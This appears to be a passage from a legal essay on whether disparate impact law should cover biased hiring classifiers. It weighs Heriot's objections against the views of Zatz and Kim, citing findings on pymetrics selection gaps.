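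Gaps that are both large and significant seem to be less common, since Bommasani and colleagues found them against Black applicants in only about 11% of the pymetrics positions they could examine. That figure is not a fair test of Heriot's claim, because the vendor tried to remove disparities from its models and the researchers did not count small gaps. But it does suggest that under a rule requiring both, many criteria would not trigger a presumption. Even when one did, the employer could still show business necessity. Heriot replies that proving necessity is so expensive that many employers will hire according to group to avoid having to do it.

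If the law prohibited only unequal treatment, the members of B in the screening example would have no claim, because the company applied the same threshold to all 2,000 applicants. A defender of this result can add that the company has its own reasons to fix a bad classifier, because a competitor could hire the capable people it rejects. This argument is often good, but it fails when the labels came from supervisors' biased ratings, because the company's records would show no mistakes, and when the competitor buys its scores from the same vendor.

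The deeper disagreement is about whether the company treated each of those 100 individuals unequally. Zatz thinks it did, because they would have passed if their group had made no difference to their lives. On Heriot's view it did not, because it applied the same rule to everyone, and the law should not hold it responsible for differences that arose elsewhere.

Her objection is stronger against some of the proposed extensions than against the rule in Griggs. Disparate impact law limits claims to listed characteristics. An unfairness standard without that limit could require a company to defend its treatment of any group that did badly, and every selection process produces such a group. Kim's proposal keeps the list but makes the defence harder, so an employer could lose over a small gap in selection rates because it could not explain an accurate model. The objection largely does not apply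 to credit reporting law, which gives every applicant the same rights regardless of selection rates.
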